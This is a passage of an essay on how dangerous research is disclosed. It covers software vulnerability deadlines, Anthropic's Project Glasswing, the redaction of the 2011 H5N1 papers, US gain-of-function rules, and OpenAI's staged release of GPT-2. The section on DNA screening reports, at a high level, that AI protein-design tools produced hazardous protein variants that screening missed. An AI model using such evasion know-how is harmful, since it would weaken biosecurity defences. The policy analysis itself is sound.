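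Locks are a less favourable case for disclosure. In 2003 the computer security researcher Matt Blaze published a weakness in the master-key systems that many large buildings use. The only simple, complete remedy was to give up master keys, and someone would have had to replace each building's locks by hand. Locksmiths accused Blaze of irresponsibility, although publishing a weakness was normal in computer security. Shevlane and Dafoe use the dispute to warn that a field's customs can rest on assumptions about how easy problems are to fix, and that AI researchers had borrowed their customs largely from computer security.

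### AI harms that nobody can patch

A deadline works by putting pressure on someone who can fix the problem. For voice fraud, or a flood of machine-written reviews on a website, it isn't clear who should receive the 90 days' notice. The makers of one voice generator could change their product, but criminals could use another.

Automatic detection is the closest equivalent to a patch for such harms, but it has worked less well. Grover's developers hoped their model, which writes fake news articles, would also help detect them. But when they filtered its articles through a detector, the ones that got through were harder to detect unless they trained the detector on many new examples. Detecting fake voices on the phone might also mean monitoring ordinary calls and wrongly flagging some of them.

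Some defences against impersonation exist. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that a bank used one of the company's models to help stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer, after an attacker had broken into a customer's email account and made spoofed phone calls. A company can also require staff to call back on a known number before paying. However, each organisation has to adopt these measures for itself, and one bank's precautions do not protect another bank's customers.

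Shevlane and Dafoe's warning therefore holds up reasonably well for these harms, though it is stronger against releasing tools than against releasing information. To change its payment rules, a company needs to know that convincing voice imitation is possible, but it doesn't need a copy of the voice generator. If it already knows, another demonstration adds little.

Shevlane and Dafoe suggest that their framework also applies to people who use a technology carelessly. The researcher may then be able to fix the technology before publishing, which is more promising than trying to make every user careful.

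### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The announcement, which Willison quotes, warned that such capabilities would soon spread, possibly to developers less committed to using them safely. Anthropic didn't release the model to the public at that point. Through Project Glasswing it gave access to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software, so that they could fix flaws in it before attackers had a similar model. The value of this structured access depended on how long attackers would take to get one.

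Within about a month, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities that they rated high or critical. By October, the project had verified at least 129,000 flaws of all kinds, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026).

Fixing the flaws went much more slowly, especially in open-source software. Anthropic's running totals show that by 2 November its models had found 37,966 candidate flaws there. Outside security firms had checked 6,376 of them and confirmed 94%. Anthropic had reported 5,087 findings to 680 projects, some without that outside check, and knew of patches for 629, or about 12%. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217, the number marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger. The security company calls this "a staggering failure".

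Companies patched their own code much faster than open-source projects did. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, and business customers used another Anthropic model to patch over 2,100 in three weeks. Open-source projects, which often rely on volunteers, took two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw, and some volunteers asked Anthropic to slow down. A single patch may still be as easy to write as Shevlane and Dafoe described, but a volunteer who receives 50 reports can't write 50 patches in two weeks.

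The backlog also starts before any deadline. Anthropic had confirmed many flaws that it did not yet have the capacity to report. In the example above, the situation for these flaws is worse than under silence, because not even the vendor knows about them.

VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 catalogued vulnerabilities that it could attribute to Anthropic, and doubts that the danger was as great as the company suggested. The low number is some evidence for that doubt, but it is also roughly what one would expect if withholding the details had worked, or if attackers had plenty of other flaws to use.

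### Shorter deadlines and slower maintainers

AI has also made it more likely that two groups will find the same flaw. In Anthropic's ledger, findings marked as duplicates rose from 2 in early September to 1,670 in early November. VulnCheck thinks that others are finding and fixing flaws while Anthropic's reports wait. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) also reports that rediscovery is increasing, and concludes that a flaw can no longer be expected to stay private for 90 days. For reports made from January 2027, the company will allow 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for the rest.

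Project Zero is making a similar change in stages. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, announced that it would publish every flaw 90 days after reporting it, with the deadline falling to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 in January 2028. Project Zero has also dropped the grace period and the extra month for installing patches. AI can now work out a flaw from its patch so quickly that Silvanovich treats the delay as zero, which makes a month of secrecy after the patch fairly pointless. This ability also weakens Project Zero's older argument that few attackers had the skill to use its reports. Anthropic still waits after a patch to give users time to install it, but has shortened the wait from 45 days to 30.

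A shorter deadline helps only if it makes the vendor faster. Suppose the researcher in the example sets a 30-day deadline and the vendor releases a patch on day 28. Users are then exposed for 20 days if attackers discover the flaw late and 38 days if they discover it early, so the shorter deadline does at least as well as any of the three policies in the table. But if the vendor still needs 80 days, attackers learn from the publication on day 30 about a flaw that users can't fix until day 100. Exposure rises from 20 days to 70 with late discovery and stays at 90 with early discovery.

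Vendors raised this problem when Project Zero consulted them, and it is the main reason for the gradual schedule. They also worried that short deadlines would push Project Zero's reports ahead of more severe flaws from other sources, and that vendors who couldn't meet the deadline would stop trying. CERT/CC has long held that going below 45 days "won't realistically help the problem". It was judging organisations that didn't have AI to help write their patches, so its view may no longer hold for well-staffed vendors, though it still looks right for volunteer projects.

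Some flaws will take longer to fix, whatever the deadline. Anthropic makes exceptions to its deadline for critical infrastructure and for flaws that require changes to a technical specification. Flaws in the mathematics of encryption can be even harder to fix.

A deadline also loses its force if the researcher doesn't enforce it. In June VulnCheck counted 10 findings that had passed Anthropic's 90-day limit without publication. In November Anthropic acknowledged that some serious flaws were overdue and gave their maintainers another 30 days. The extra time may well have protected users, but vendors who expect it have less reason to hurry. Silvanovich instead made publication independent of whether a fix exists, partly because her team can no longer negotiate over each flaw. It now finds several a week in products where it used to find a few a year.

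Researchers also disagree about whom to tell before the deadline. Glasswing partners originally worked under confidentiality terms that, according to Tech Brew, they had requested themselves. Anthropic relaxed the terms in May. Computing's *Anthropic softens restrictions on Mythos vulnerability reporting* quotes a letter from the US congressman Josh Gottheimer arguing that no contract should stop an organisation from warning others about urgent risks. Project Zero's experience supports more caution, because sharing reports with third parties led to a greater risk of leaks and slower patches.

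The US government has started a coordination programme called Gold Eagle to help with the volume of reports. *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) reports that experts thought the programme's promises were overblown, but that it could help organisations decide what to patch first.

Anthropic tries to agree on a manageable pace with maintainers before it sends them many reports, and includes a suggested patch where it can. It also offers a free scanning service that sends findings to projects that sign up, without human review. Maintainers do not have to wait for Anthropic's reviewers, but they have to check the findings themselves. Of the first 34 published reports to curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, the maintainers rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities and confirmed six, all of low severity.

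## Bird flu experiments and biological data: publication with restricted details

Because a virus can't be patched like software, scientists and officials have tried to publish dangerous findings in biology while giving the details only to people who need them. The US government attempted this with two bird flu papers in 2011 and gave up after about four months. In 2025 a group led by Microsoft made a similar arrangement work for a study of DNA screening.

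H5N1, the influenza strain usually called bird flu, has infected people since 1997, nearly always through close contact with poultry. By May 2012 the World Health Organization (WHO) had confirmed 604 human cases, 357 of them fatal. The virus doesn't pass easily between people, and in 2011 nobody knew whether it ever could.

Two groups funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) were trying to find out, one led by Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin and the other by Ron Fouchier at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam. The groups worked independently and used different methods, but each produced a modified virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as a stand-in for people. Kawaoka sent his paper to *Nature* and Fouchier sent his to *Science*. According to *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks*, a report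 for the US Congress (Gottron and Shea, 2012), NIH didn't know that the results had dual uses until the groups submitted their manuscripts.

### The request for redaction

The government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts, what the journals should do. According to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu*, its members argued for five and a half weeks, in hundreds of emails and more than 24 hours of conference calls. On 21 November 2011 they unanimously recommended that the journals print the general conclusions but leave out the methods and data that would let someone repeat the work. In a statement reprinted in the National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013), the members called this "an unprecedented recommendation for work in the life sciences".

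The government endorsed the advice in December but had no power to enforce it. In 2005 it had tried to influence a journal over a paper on botulinum toxin, and the journal published the paper anyway. This time both journals agreed to wait. In January 2012 Kawaoka, Fouchier and other flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in such experiments, and the pause was still in force in July.

In addition to the redactions, officials promised a secure system through which scientists and health officials with a legitimate need could read the full papers. Without it, the people responsible for spotting a pandemic would know that one was possible but would not have the redacted details.

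### Why the sharing system failed

In February 2012 the WHO brought 22 people together in Geneva, including the researchers and representatives of countries where H5N1 was circulating. They asked who would control access to the full papers, who would qualify for it, how to send the material securely and whether recipients would keep it confidential. They had no workable answers and didn't expect to find any quickly.

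The countries with the most H5N1 had a strong claim to the details because they had to monitor outbreaks and they supplied the virus samples. Under an agreement that WHO members had adopted only the year before, countries share flu virus samples and in return receive a share of the benefits from research on them. Gottron and Shea point out that some of these countries might have seen restrictions on the results as a breach of that agreement and become less willing to send samples.

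Participants also doubted that redaction would hide much. Both groups had used familiar methods, so a knowledgeable scientist could probably work out the missing details. The participants concluded that redaction was "not viable" for these two papers, though it might be necessary for others in future.

GBH's *Bird Flu Studies Mired in Export Control Law Limbo* (2012) explains that export law also caused a problem. American and Dutch rules restrict the transfer abroad of information that could help someone make weapons. They exempt basic research only if scientists share it openly, so the two groups lost the exemption when they agreed to limit distribution. The organisers of the board's next meeting had to obtain special licences from both governments before the international experts attending could read the revised manuscripts, and the experts had to return their paper copies afterwards.

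The decision to share the papers selectively made it harder to share them with people in other countries. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist on the board, recalled officials saying that legal and security obstacles ruled out a system that gave only some readers access. The board then had to choose between recommending full publication and recommending none.

### The board's reversal

The board met again on 29 and 30 March 2012 to consider revised versions of both papers. All the voting members supported publishing Kawaoka's paper in full. They voted 12 to 6 in favour of publishing the data, methods and conclusions in Fouchier's paper after some scientific clarifications.

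The majority thought that neither revised paper would help anyone cause harm in the near term, because the modified viruses didn't appear to be both highly lethal and able to spread through the air. They also saw more benefit than before, since health officials could use the findings to watch for similar changes in wild viruses and choose better strains for vaccines. They thought other countries might cooperate less if the United States was seen to hold back useful health information. CIDRAP's *Nature calls for publishing full H5N1 studies, pending safety review* (2012) reports that the journal's editors reached a similar view in February, judging that withholding the full papers endangered human health more than publishing them endangered security.

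The six dissenters thought that publication would be irreversible, that Fouchier's data could soon help someone misuse the virus, and that the benefits would come slowly if at all. Wild viruses might change in other ways, and health officials who focused too much on the changes in the paper could miss the ones that mattered. They also thought existing surveillance was too weak to catch a highly transmissible strain before it spread, so the data would help defenders only after years of investment in surveillance.

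I find the dissenters' point about timing persuasive, but it depends on their view that Fouchier's virus had remained highly dangerous, which the majority disputed. Outsiders can't fully settle the disagreement, because the board also relied on unpublished epidemiological data and a classified briefing. Independent discovery favoured the majority's position, since two groups had reached similar results at almost the same time by different routes, and a third would probably have done so before long.

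The votes are weak evidence that the board had come to prefer openness. The papers had changed, and National Geographic's *Why did a US advisory board reverse its stance* reports that Paul Keim, the acting chair, suspected the board would have voted against the original versions. The option the board had chosen in November was also no longer available. Both the majority and the minority still wanted a way to give sensitive findings to selected readers, and the board urged the government to build one quickly. One dissenter, Michael Osterholm, complained to NIH that the review process was flawed. Scientific American's *Bias Accusation Rattles U.S. Biosecurity Board that OK'd Mutant Flu Publications* covers the dispute that followed.

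*Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May. Dutch export controls were still holding up Fouchier's paper in April, and *Science* published it on 22 June. *Nature*'s editors said they would not consider redacting key details or limiting access to selected readers in future, while *Science*'s editors supported an international system for giving restricted details to readers with a need to know.

Another journal did print a redacted paper the following year, on a newly discovered and highly lethal toxin for which there was no countermeasure. In a 2013 editorial, *Redaction of sensitive data in the publication of dual use research*, Casadevall, Enquist and colleagues treat this as a precedent. All six had signed the board's statement in favour of redacting the bird flu papers.

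### US rules from 2012 to 2026

The government issued its first general policy on such research in March 2012, on the day the board began its second meeting. Agencies had to check the life-science projects they funded for seven kinds of experiment on any of 15 listed pathogens and toxins. If a project posed a serious risk of misuse, the agency and the researchers had to agree on precautions, which could include deciding how to publish the results. If precautions weren't enough, the agency could request voluntary redaction, classify the work or stop paying for it.

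A second policy in 2014 required universities and other research institutions to review such work as well. In October of that year, after safety lapses at federal laboratories, the government paused funding for experiments expected to make influenza and two coronaviruses more dangerous. It lifted the pause in December 2017, when the health department began a pre-funding review of proposed experiments that might create enhanced pandemic pathogens.

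In 2024 the government combined these rules into a single policy covering more pathogens. Institutions had prepared to follow it from 6 May 2025, but the day before, President Trump signed an executive order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, to end federal funding of "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning work that makes a biological agent more harmful. The order gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace the 2024 policy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*.

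The White House released the replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, on 28 July 2026, almost eleven months late. In the meantime, Harvard Medical School told its researchers that the order had superseded the 2024 policy and that work meeting the new definition was on hold.

Federal agencies may no longer fund research that seeks any of seven outcomes, or has a substantial risk of producing them, if serious harm to society could result. The outcomes include making a biological agent more transmissible and helping it resist treatment. They closely resemble the seven kinds of experiment in the 2012 policy, but the new rules cover all biological agents, not just those on a list. If a project does not seek one of these outcomes but has a smaller risk of producing it, a single independent board must review the project before an agency can fund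 it. Researchers who fail to recognise and report dangerous work can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

*New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) reports that agencies had 90 days to set up the board and 120 to publish guidance. Projects that NIH suspended in June 2025 stay suspended until both are in place. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* gave mid-November as the expected implementation date.

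The American Society for Microbiology objects that the broad categories in the new U.S. rules will hamper preparation for outbreaks. Some scientists who favour tighter regulation worry that the vague wording will complicate the rules, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). Rules based on a list of pathogens don't cover those left off it, but researchers can at least tell whether a project is covered.

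The government left publication largely to the journals. It suggests that editors consider stricter review for manuscripts on potentially dangerous work, and authors must describe their precautions only if a journal asks. However, the definition of serious harm includes harm that information could do, so reviewers can count the danger of publishing the results as a reason not to fund the experiment.

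### Review before funding and review before publication

If a funder turns down a proposal, the result is never produced, at least in that laboratory, and cannot leak. By the time a manuscript reaches a journal, the researchers know the result, the journal's reviewers have read it, and colleagues may have heard about it at a conference. The government then has to persuade researchers who have already done the work and want credit for it. The H5N1 papers reached the board at this stage, and the board said that officials should identify such problems much earlier.

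The funder also has more power. Researchers who want a grant must accept its conditions, but an American journal that has a manuscript can usually publish what it likes. Fouchier said this was why the Dutch government wanted to stop him from submitting his revised paper to *Science*.

But funders have to judge research before anyone has seen the results. In its first check under the 2012 policy, NIH looked at 785 projects that used the listed pathogens or toxins and classed ten of them, about 1.3%, as research of concern. Gottron and Shea worry that officials who so rarely find research of concern will come to expect none. Some dangerous results are also unexpected. In 2001, researchers working on mousepox, which was not on the list, made a chance finding with worrying implications for smallpox vaccines. To deal with such surprises, the 2026 policy requires researchers to stop and notify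 the funder within 24 hours if their work may have become dangerous.

Funding rules also don't cover research that the government doesn't pay for. When the first policy appeared, federal money supported only about 53% of basic research in the United States. The 2026 policy calls for institutions that receive federal money to report privately funded work of this kind too, but a ban that covered other funders would need legislation.

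A reviewer who wrongly rejects a proposal may lose the whole finding, including the part that would have been safe to publish, while one who wrongly restricts a manuscript only delays some details, which the journal can print later. In 2011 even the board members who wanted to withhold the methods thought the world should know that H5N1 could become transmissible between mammals. If NIH had refused to fund the experiments, health officials might not have had that warning.

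Companies that fund their own AI research can review it at both stages, but these rules give them little reason to. The 2026 policy exempts purely computational work, including software that designs new biological agents, unless a foreign entity of concern is involved. The White House will instead set up a group to monitor AI in biology. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) contrasts this monitoring with an outright ban.

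### The DNA screening study

Some companies that make DNA for laboratories use software to check orders for sequences linked to dangerous proteins or organisms. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025) reports that freely available AI design software could produce altered versions of hazardous proteins that these screening tools did not reliably detect. The study was done entirely on computers, so it did not show whether the altered proteins would work.

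The team then handled the weakness much as security researchers handle a software flaw. Microsoft says the project began in late 2023 and stayed confidential for two years. The team, which included people from outside Microsoft who worked on screening, developed patches and deployed them before *Science* published the paper in October 2025. The patches greatly improved detection but didn't make it complete.

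The published paper explains the problem and the remedy. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit organisation in Geneva, holds the sensitive data and code and releases them in tiers by hazard level. Applicants tell IBBIS who they are and what they want the material for, and if approved, they sign an agreement on how they will use it. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to fund the system. Under the plan, IBBIS can relax the restrictions if material becomes less hazardous, and can hand its role over to another trusted organisation if it can't continue.

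This answers most of the questions that participants at the WHO meeting in 2012 could not. They had two finished papers, an impatient public and no organisation ready to manage the restricted details. The Microsoft team had two years to find such an organisation, and a journal was willing to publish without material that readers would normally expect. Microsoft counts a modified approach to peer review among the project's results. *Science* had supported restricted access in principle since 2012, whereas *Nature* would have flatly refused it that year.

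The withheld material also had fewer legitimate users than the details of the H5N1 papers, and they were easier to identify. It is most useful to people who build or test screening software, who can protect everyone else by improving that software. Flu surveillance depends on laboratories in many countries, some of which had supplied the viruses and could reasonably object to a foreign committee deciding whether they qualified for access. IBBIS would have had a much harder job with the H5N1 papers, and a trusted keeper alone might not have been enough.

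There is less evidence on how well the system protects the data over time. It has run for little more than a year, and a skilled team could repeat the work without asking IBBIS, because the design software is public. In that case the patches matter more than the secrecy, but they protect only against orders that are screened. Microsoft's *Strengthening biosecurity in the era of AI* (2026) says that most screening is still voluntary and that standards vary between companies. Someone who wants to avoid detection can therefore look for a company that doesn't screen orders.

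### Limits on data for biological models

Developers of AI models for biology can also restrict the training data. Evo 2's training data included DNA from across the tree of life but excluded viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. This exclusion made the model poor at tasks involving those viruses. Its developers released the weights openly in 2025, so scientists could still use it freely for most other work.

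The protection is limited because many viral genomes are public. Anyone with the weights and enough skill can train the model further on the missing data, and researchers who did this with Evo 2 recovered part of the missing ability. Leaving data out therefore makes misuse harder mainly for people who couldn't do the extra training.

Developers who don't release a model's weights can control who uses it, as some companies do with language models. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, proposes tiers of access in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026). The most capable tools would go only to users who pass stricter checks.

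Other biosecurity researchers have proposed grading the data itself, with "biosecurity data levels" modelled on laboratory safety levels. Most biological data would stay open, with controls only on the small part that could most help a model make pathogens more dangerous. This can work only for unpublished data. It would also bring back some of the difficulties of 2012, since vaccine developers and surveillance laboratories around the world would have good reasons to ask for the restricted data, and someone would have to decide which of them to trust.

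## GPT-2: the first AI model released in stages

In February 2019 OpenAI, then a non-profit research lab in San Francisco, announced a language model called GPT-2 and declined to release most of it. A language model learns to predict the next word in a text, and it can write whole passages by predicting one word after another. GPT-2 had learned from 8 million web pages and wrote more coherently than earlier models. Unlike the H5N1 researchers, who had to deal with journals and a government panel, OpenAI had no such panel to consult. It also had no power over other labs, so it could slow the spread of the technology only if others who could build a similar model also chose to hold back.

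### OpenAI's reasons

In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI worried that people would use GPT-2 to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, fill social media with fake or abusive posts, and automate spam and phishing. It published a paper, the smallest version of the model and the code for generating text with it, but withheld the training data, the training code and the weights of the larger versions.

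OpenAI called its approach to releasing GPT-2 an experiment and said it wasn't sure the decision was right. It knew that other researchers could reproduce the model, but it hoped to limit how many would do so at first and to give the field time to discuss what such models might do.

Toby Shevlane, who had worked on the "Goldilocks zone" argument, followed the episode for his doctoral thesis, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, and interviewed 37 people, some of them at OpenAI. He reports that the staff were also thinking about later systems. One senior member expected progress to speed up and thought that, to be ready in five years, the field had to start changing its publication norms while this still seemed "like a big joke". OpenAI also wanted to raise its concerns before someone else released the capability in the usual way. In January, Google researchers had listed generating "realistic,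 long articles" among the exciting uses of a similar model.

### Four releases in nine months

At first OpenAI promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. In May it announced a "staged release", in which it would publish larger versions one at a time and study the effects of each before deciding on the next. Larger versions had more parameters and generally produced better text.

| Date in 2019 | Version released to everyone | Released with it |
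|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million parameters | The paper and the code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four versions, for building detectors |
| 20 August | 774 million | A template contract for sharing models with other organisations |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | A detector for GPT-2's writing |

Meanwhile, four outside groups studied the versions that the public couldn't yet download. Each signed a non-commercial agreement, used the model through a secure connection, or both. Researchers at the University of Oregon looked for biases, and a group at the University of Texas at Austin studied whether statistical tests could still detect GPT-2's writing after someone had trained the model further on a particular subject.

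Researchers at Cornell University asked people how credible they found news stories written by GPT-2. On a ten-point scale, the 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million-parameter version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI said the small difference between the last two scores made it more inclined to release the full model. Staged release should work this way, with measurements at one stage informing the decision about the next.

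The other findings were less reassuring. A centre on terrorism at the Middlebury Institute trained GPT-2 further on four kinds of extremist writing, including white supremacist and jihadist texts, and it produced propaganda consistent with each. OpenAI's own detector recognised the full model's writing about 95% of the time. If a website checked a million posts, 10,000 of them machine-written, and the detector was right about 95% of each kind, it would catch 9,500 machine-written posts but also flag 49,500 that people wrote. About five in six of the flagged posts would therefore be human-written. In August OpenAI had estimated that a usable detector would need to be right at least 99.9% of the time.

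By November OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse". *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explains that the lab watched public websites and forums with a history of spreading disinformation. Some people discussed using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but nobody posted code for it, and those discussing misuse seemed to know little about machine learning. The lab thought press coverage of its announcement had prompted the early talk, which had faded by May. It could not see what governments or sophisticated criminals were doing, though it knew several governments had experimented with the model.

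### The developers who held back

A team from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI announced Grover, a fake-news model, in late May. The team did not release the largest version publicly, partly because of OpenAI's argument, according to Lawfare. But it published the full training code, which OpenAI had not done, and sent the weights to researchers who asked by email. Rowan Zellers, the lead author, told Shevlane that he checked applicants by Googling their names. Zellers thought that keeping such models from researchers was the greater danger, and had held back the largest version mainly to avoid annoying people.

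AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, limited the public version of its text generator to the size of the public versions of GPT-2 and Grover. It thought OpenAI had overstated the danger of fake news, but said it was following OpenAI's lead out of respect for colleagues who had thought hard about the problem. Hugging Face, a company committed to open-source AI, also waited to release a large model. One of its staff told Shevlane that releasing one first would have been unfair to OpenAI, whose work Hugging Face had borrowed.

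In June Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, announced that he had rebuilt the largest GPT-2 in his free time. The work took about 200 hours and some $43,000 worth of computing, which Google gave him. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, Leahy said he would publish the model on 1 July unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to. OpenAI's policy director called him and described how propagandists might use it, but Leahy still leaned towards releasing it.

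A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of very advanced AI, then told Leahy that the model would probably do little harm, but that developers would one day need to take their time over dangerous systems without others rushing ahead of them. Leahy did not want to be the famous first case of someone breaking that norm, and he kept the model private. The model was also much weaker than he had believed. In an *Addendum*, he reported that its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 109 on one standard test, compared with 8.6 for GPT-2.

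Most of these developers did not believe that GPT-2 was very dangerous. They held back out of courtesy, to protect their reputations or to set a precedent, which is close to Bicchieri's account of why people follow norms. But these motives gave them little reason to keep holding back once someone else had published.

### The replication of August 2019

When OpenAI released its third version on 20 August, it had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and none had published a full-sized model. Two days later, two master's students at Brown University published one. *OpenGPT-2* (Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues) says that the students had never worked on language models and had adapted Grover's training code. Their model performed slightly worse than the largest GPT-2 on most tests but better than the version OpenAI had just released.

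The two students estimated that training their model cost about $50,000 in cloud computing. The whole project used about ten times that, because they trained ten models, the first of which was the best. Google donated the computing. Aaron Gokaslan, one of the students, told Shevlane that the company wanted to show that its chips were good for training large models, and that it had asked the students to publish quietly. He thought that someone willing to wait more than a month could train such a model for under $10,000.

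The students had wanted to study GPT-2, but OpenAI didn't give them access. Zellers's group had also asked for access, and built Grover after learning how restricted it would be. In both cases, OpenAI's limits on researchers led to the copies it was trying to prevent. Zellers's group had withheld a model but published code, which was enough for two capable students with free computing to copy GPT-2.

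In September the software company Salesforce released a slightly larger model called CTRL, which let users choose the style and subject of the text. Grover's developers then published their largest version too, arguing that similar models were already available. OpenAI said in November that it had kept to its original plan so that others would have an example of a complete staged release, but one of its staff admitted to Shevlane that the other models had influenced the decision. Shevlane estimates that restraint by OpenAI and others delayed potential misusers' access to a model of this quality by four to seven months.

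### Criticism and OpenAI's reply

Many researchers thought OpenAI was advertising. GPT-2 was a larger version of a familiar kind of model, and one researcher joked that an improvement of 0.8 on a standard test had apparently made it dangerous. Shevlane points out that a lab can hardly avoid this suspicion, because saying that its model creates a new danger means saying that the model can do something new, which researchers hear as a claim to credit.

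Others objected that journalists had tried the full model before scientists could. The EFF, an American digital-rights group, criticised OpenAI for hinting at dangers without enough evidence. It thought OpenAI could have handled the release much better, whether or not withholding the model was right. Some critics also thought the model's text was too unreliable to help propagandists much.

Defenders of the decision replied, in articles such as The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, that fake media had never been so easy to produce, and that research could continue sustainably only if labs considered how people might misuse their models. OpenAI's staff relied more on the argument that labs needed practice. If labs waited for a model that everyone agreed was dangerous, they would have to invent a procedure and persuade their competitors to follow it when the model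 was already ready for release.

The critics seem to have been roughly right about GPT-2. Models of its quality were freely available from August, and OpenAI still found no misuse by November, although it could have missed misuse by the most capable users. The argument that staged release was useful practice doesn't depend on GPT-2 being dangerous, but practice that looks like a false alarm can also make people less willing to respond the next time. Jack Clark, who led OpenAI's policy team and later moved to Anthropic, has since become more cautious about such warnings. *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) quotes an essay in which Clark observes that people can be right about a risk and still get its timing badly wrong. He calls it a big problem to justify present policies with risks one has only imagined.

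### Why the norm did not settle

Shevlane attributes the outcome largely to how AI research is organised. One major conference in 2020 accepted over 1,000 papers from nearly 500 organisations. More than half of the papers came solely from universities, which have little power to stop their researchers from publishing. Researchers need papers to advance their careers, and a warning about a model gives them a new subject to write about. Because the field advances in small steps, most of what a team needs to copy a new model is already in the literature.

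Companies were easier to coordinate. They review papers internally before publication and employ lawyers and public relations staff who worry about releasing something that a well-known lab has called dangerous. The chip maker NVIDIA trained a model more than five times the size of GPT-2 and published the code but not the weights. In early 2020, Google and Microsoft also withheld the weights of large language models. Google said publicly that it was weighing the risks of releasing its chatbot. The evidence that risk influenced NVIDIA's and Microsoft's decisions comes from an OpenAI employee, and Shevlane could not get interviews with the researchers involved.

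Cloud providers worked against the norm because they benefit when people train large models on their machines. Google's cloud division, for example, was paying for people to train copies of GPT-2 while other parts of the company were withholding their own models.

OpenAI also could not find out how far most replication efforts had got, partly because labs keep unfinished work private and it wasn't clear whom to ask. Solaiman and colleagues therefore recommended regular channels for labs to discuss unpublished work. They also wanted a way to vet researchers once for access to several models, because each of the four partnerships had required long negotiations.

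### GPT-3 and structured access

In May 2020 OpenAI announced GPT-3, which was far larger than GPT-2. OpenAI let outsiders use the model over the internet but didn't give them a copy of the weights. It set rules, such as a ban on targeted political messaging, monitored how people used the model, and could cut off anyone who broke the rules. GPT-3 was also harder to copy because of the cost of training it, which one estimate put at around $5 million, a hundred times the figure for the Brown students' model.

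This structured access solved a persistent problem with the GPT-2 partnerships. Outside researchers could test the model without OpenAI having to trust them to keep a copy safe, although they couldn't examine its inner workings. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to control access. By then it had a for-profit arm, with GPT-3 as its first product, and it could charge for use as well as stop misuse. Labs found this much easier to keep up than staged release, which had brought in no money and meant they got less credit for their work. Many later withheld far more for commercial reasons.

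Releasing in stages was still useful. In 2021 OpenAI applied the method to CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. People soon used the released versions to steer programs that generate pictures, a use OpenAI had not foreseen and took into account in its later decisions. But a stage ends early if the next one leaks. Stability AI planned to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion through a hosted service before releasing the weights, but the weights leaked after 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

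Leahy, the best-known person to have followed OpenAI's norm, did not keep to it for long. He later co-founded EleutherAI, which builds language models and publishes their weights. EleutherAI's *why release a large language model* argues that keeping such models from selected people is infeasible and that delay does not protect society from propaganda.

### Conferences and the Partnership on AI

In 2020, NeurIPS began requiring broader impact statements and sent some papers to ethics reviewers. It accepted nearly 2,000 papers that year. Reviewers flagged 13 submissions, and the conference rejected four of them on ethical grounds. Many authors protested that their work had no particular consequences for society, and Shevlane found the statements generally poor. The organisers relaxed the requirement in 2021, when they introduced the checklist. In the 2025 version, authors must state whether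 they discuss possible harms and whether they describe safeguards for any model or dataset with a high risk of misuse. They can answer no and explain why.

A conference can refuse to publish a paper, but authors often post their papers and code online before the reviewers have finished. Conference reviewers may therefore see a result only after it is public, which is even later than the biosecurity board saw the H5N1 papers.

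The Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include companies and civil society groups, began working on publication norms with OpenAI in June 2019 and published six recommendations in 2021. It asked researchers to disclose more about the possible effects of their work and to discuss those effects routinely. It said research leaders should look for harmful effects earlier in a project and commend people who find them. Conferences and journals should consider such effects in peer review and set up a separate review for risky papers. The Partnership had no power to enforce the recommendations. When Salesforce consulted it about CTRL in 2019, its staff provided a list of questions to consider but made no recommendation about release. Salesforce kept its answers confidential.

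Researchers were more open to review than one would expect from the arguments over GPT-2. For *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues surveyed people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading conferences. They contacted 3,030 researchers in September and October 2019, just before OpenAI released the largest version of GPT-2, and 524 (17%) answered at least part of the survey. Of these, 59% agreed that research institutions should review work for possible harm before publishing it (20% strongly and 39% somewhat).

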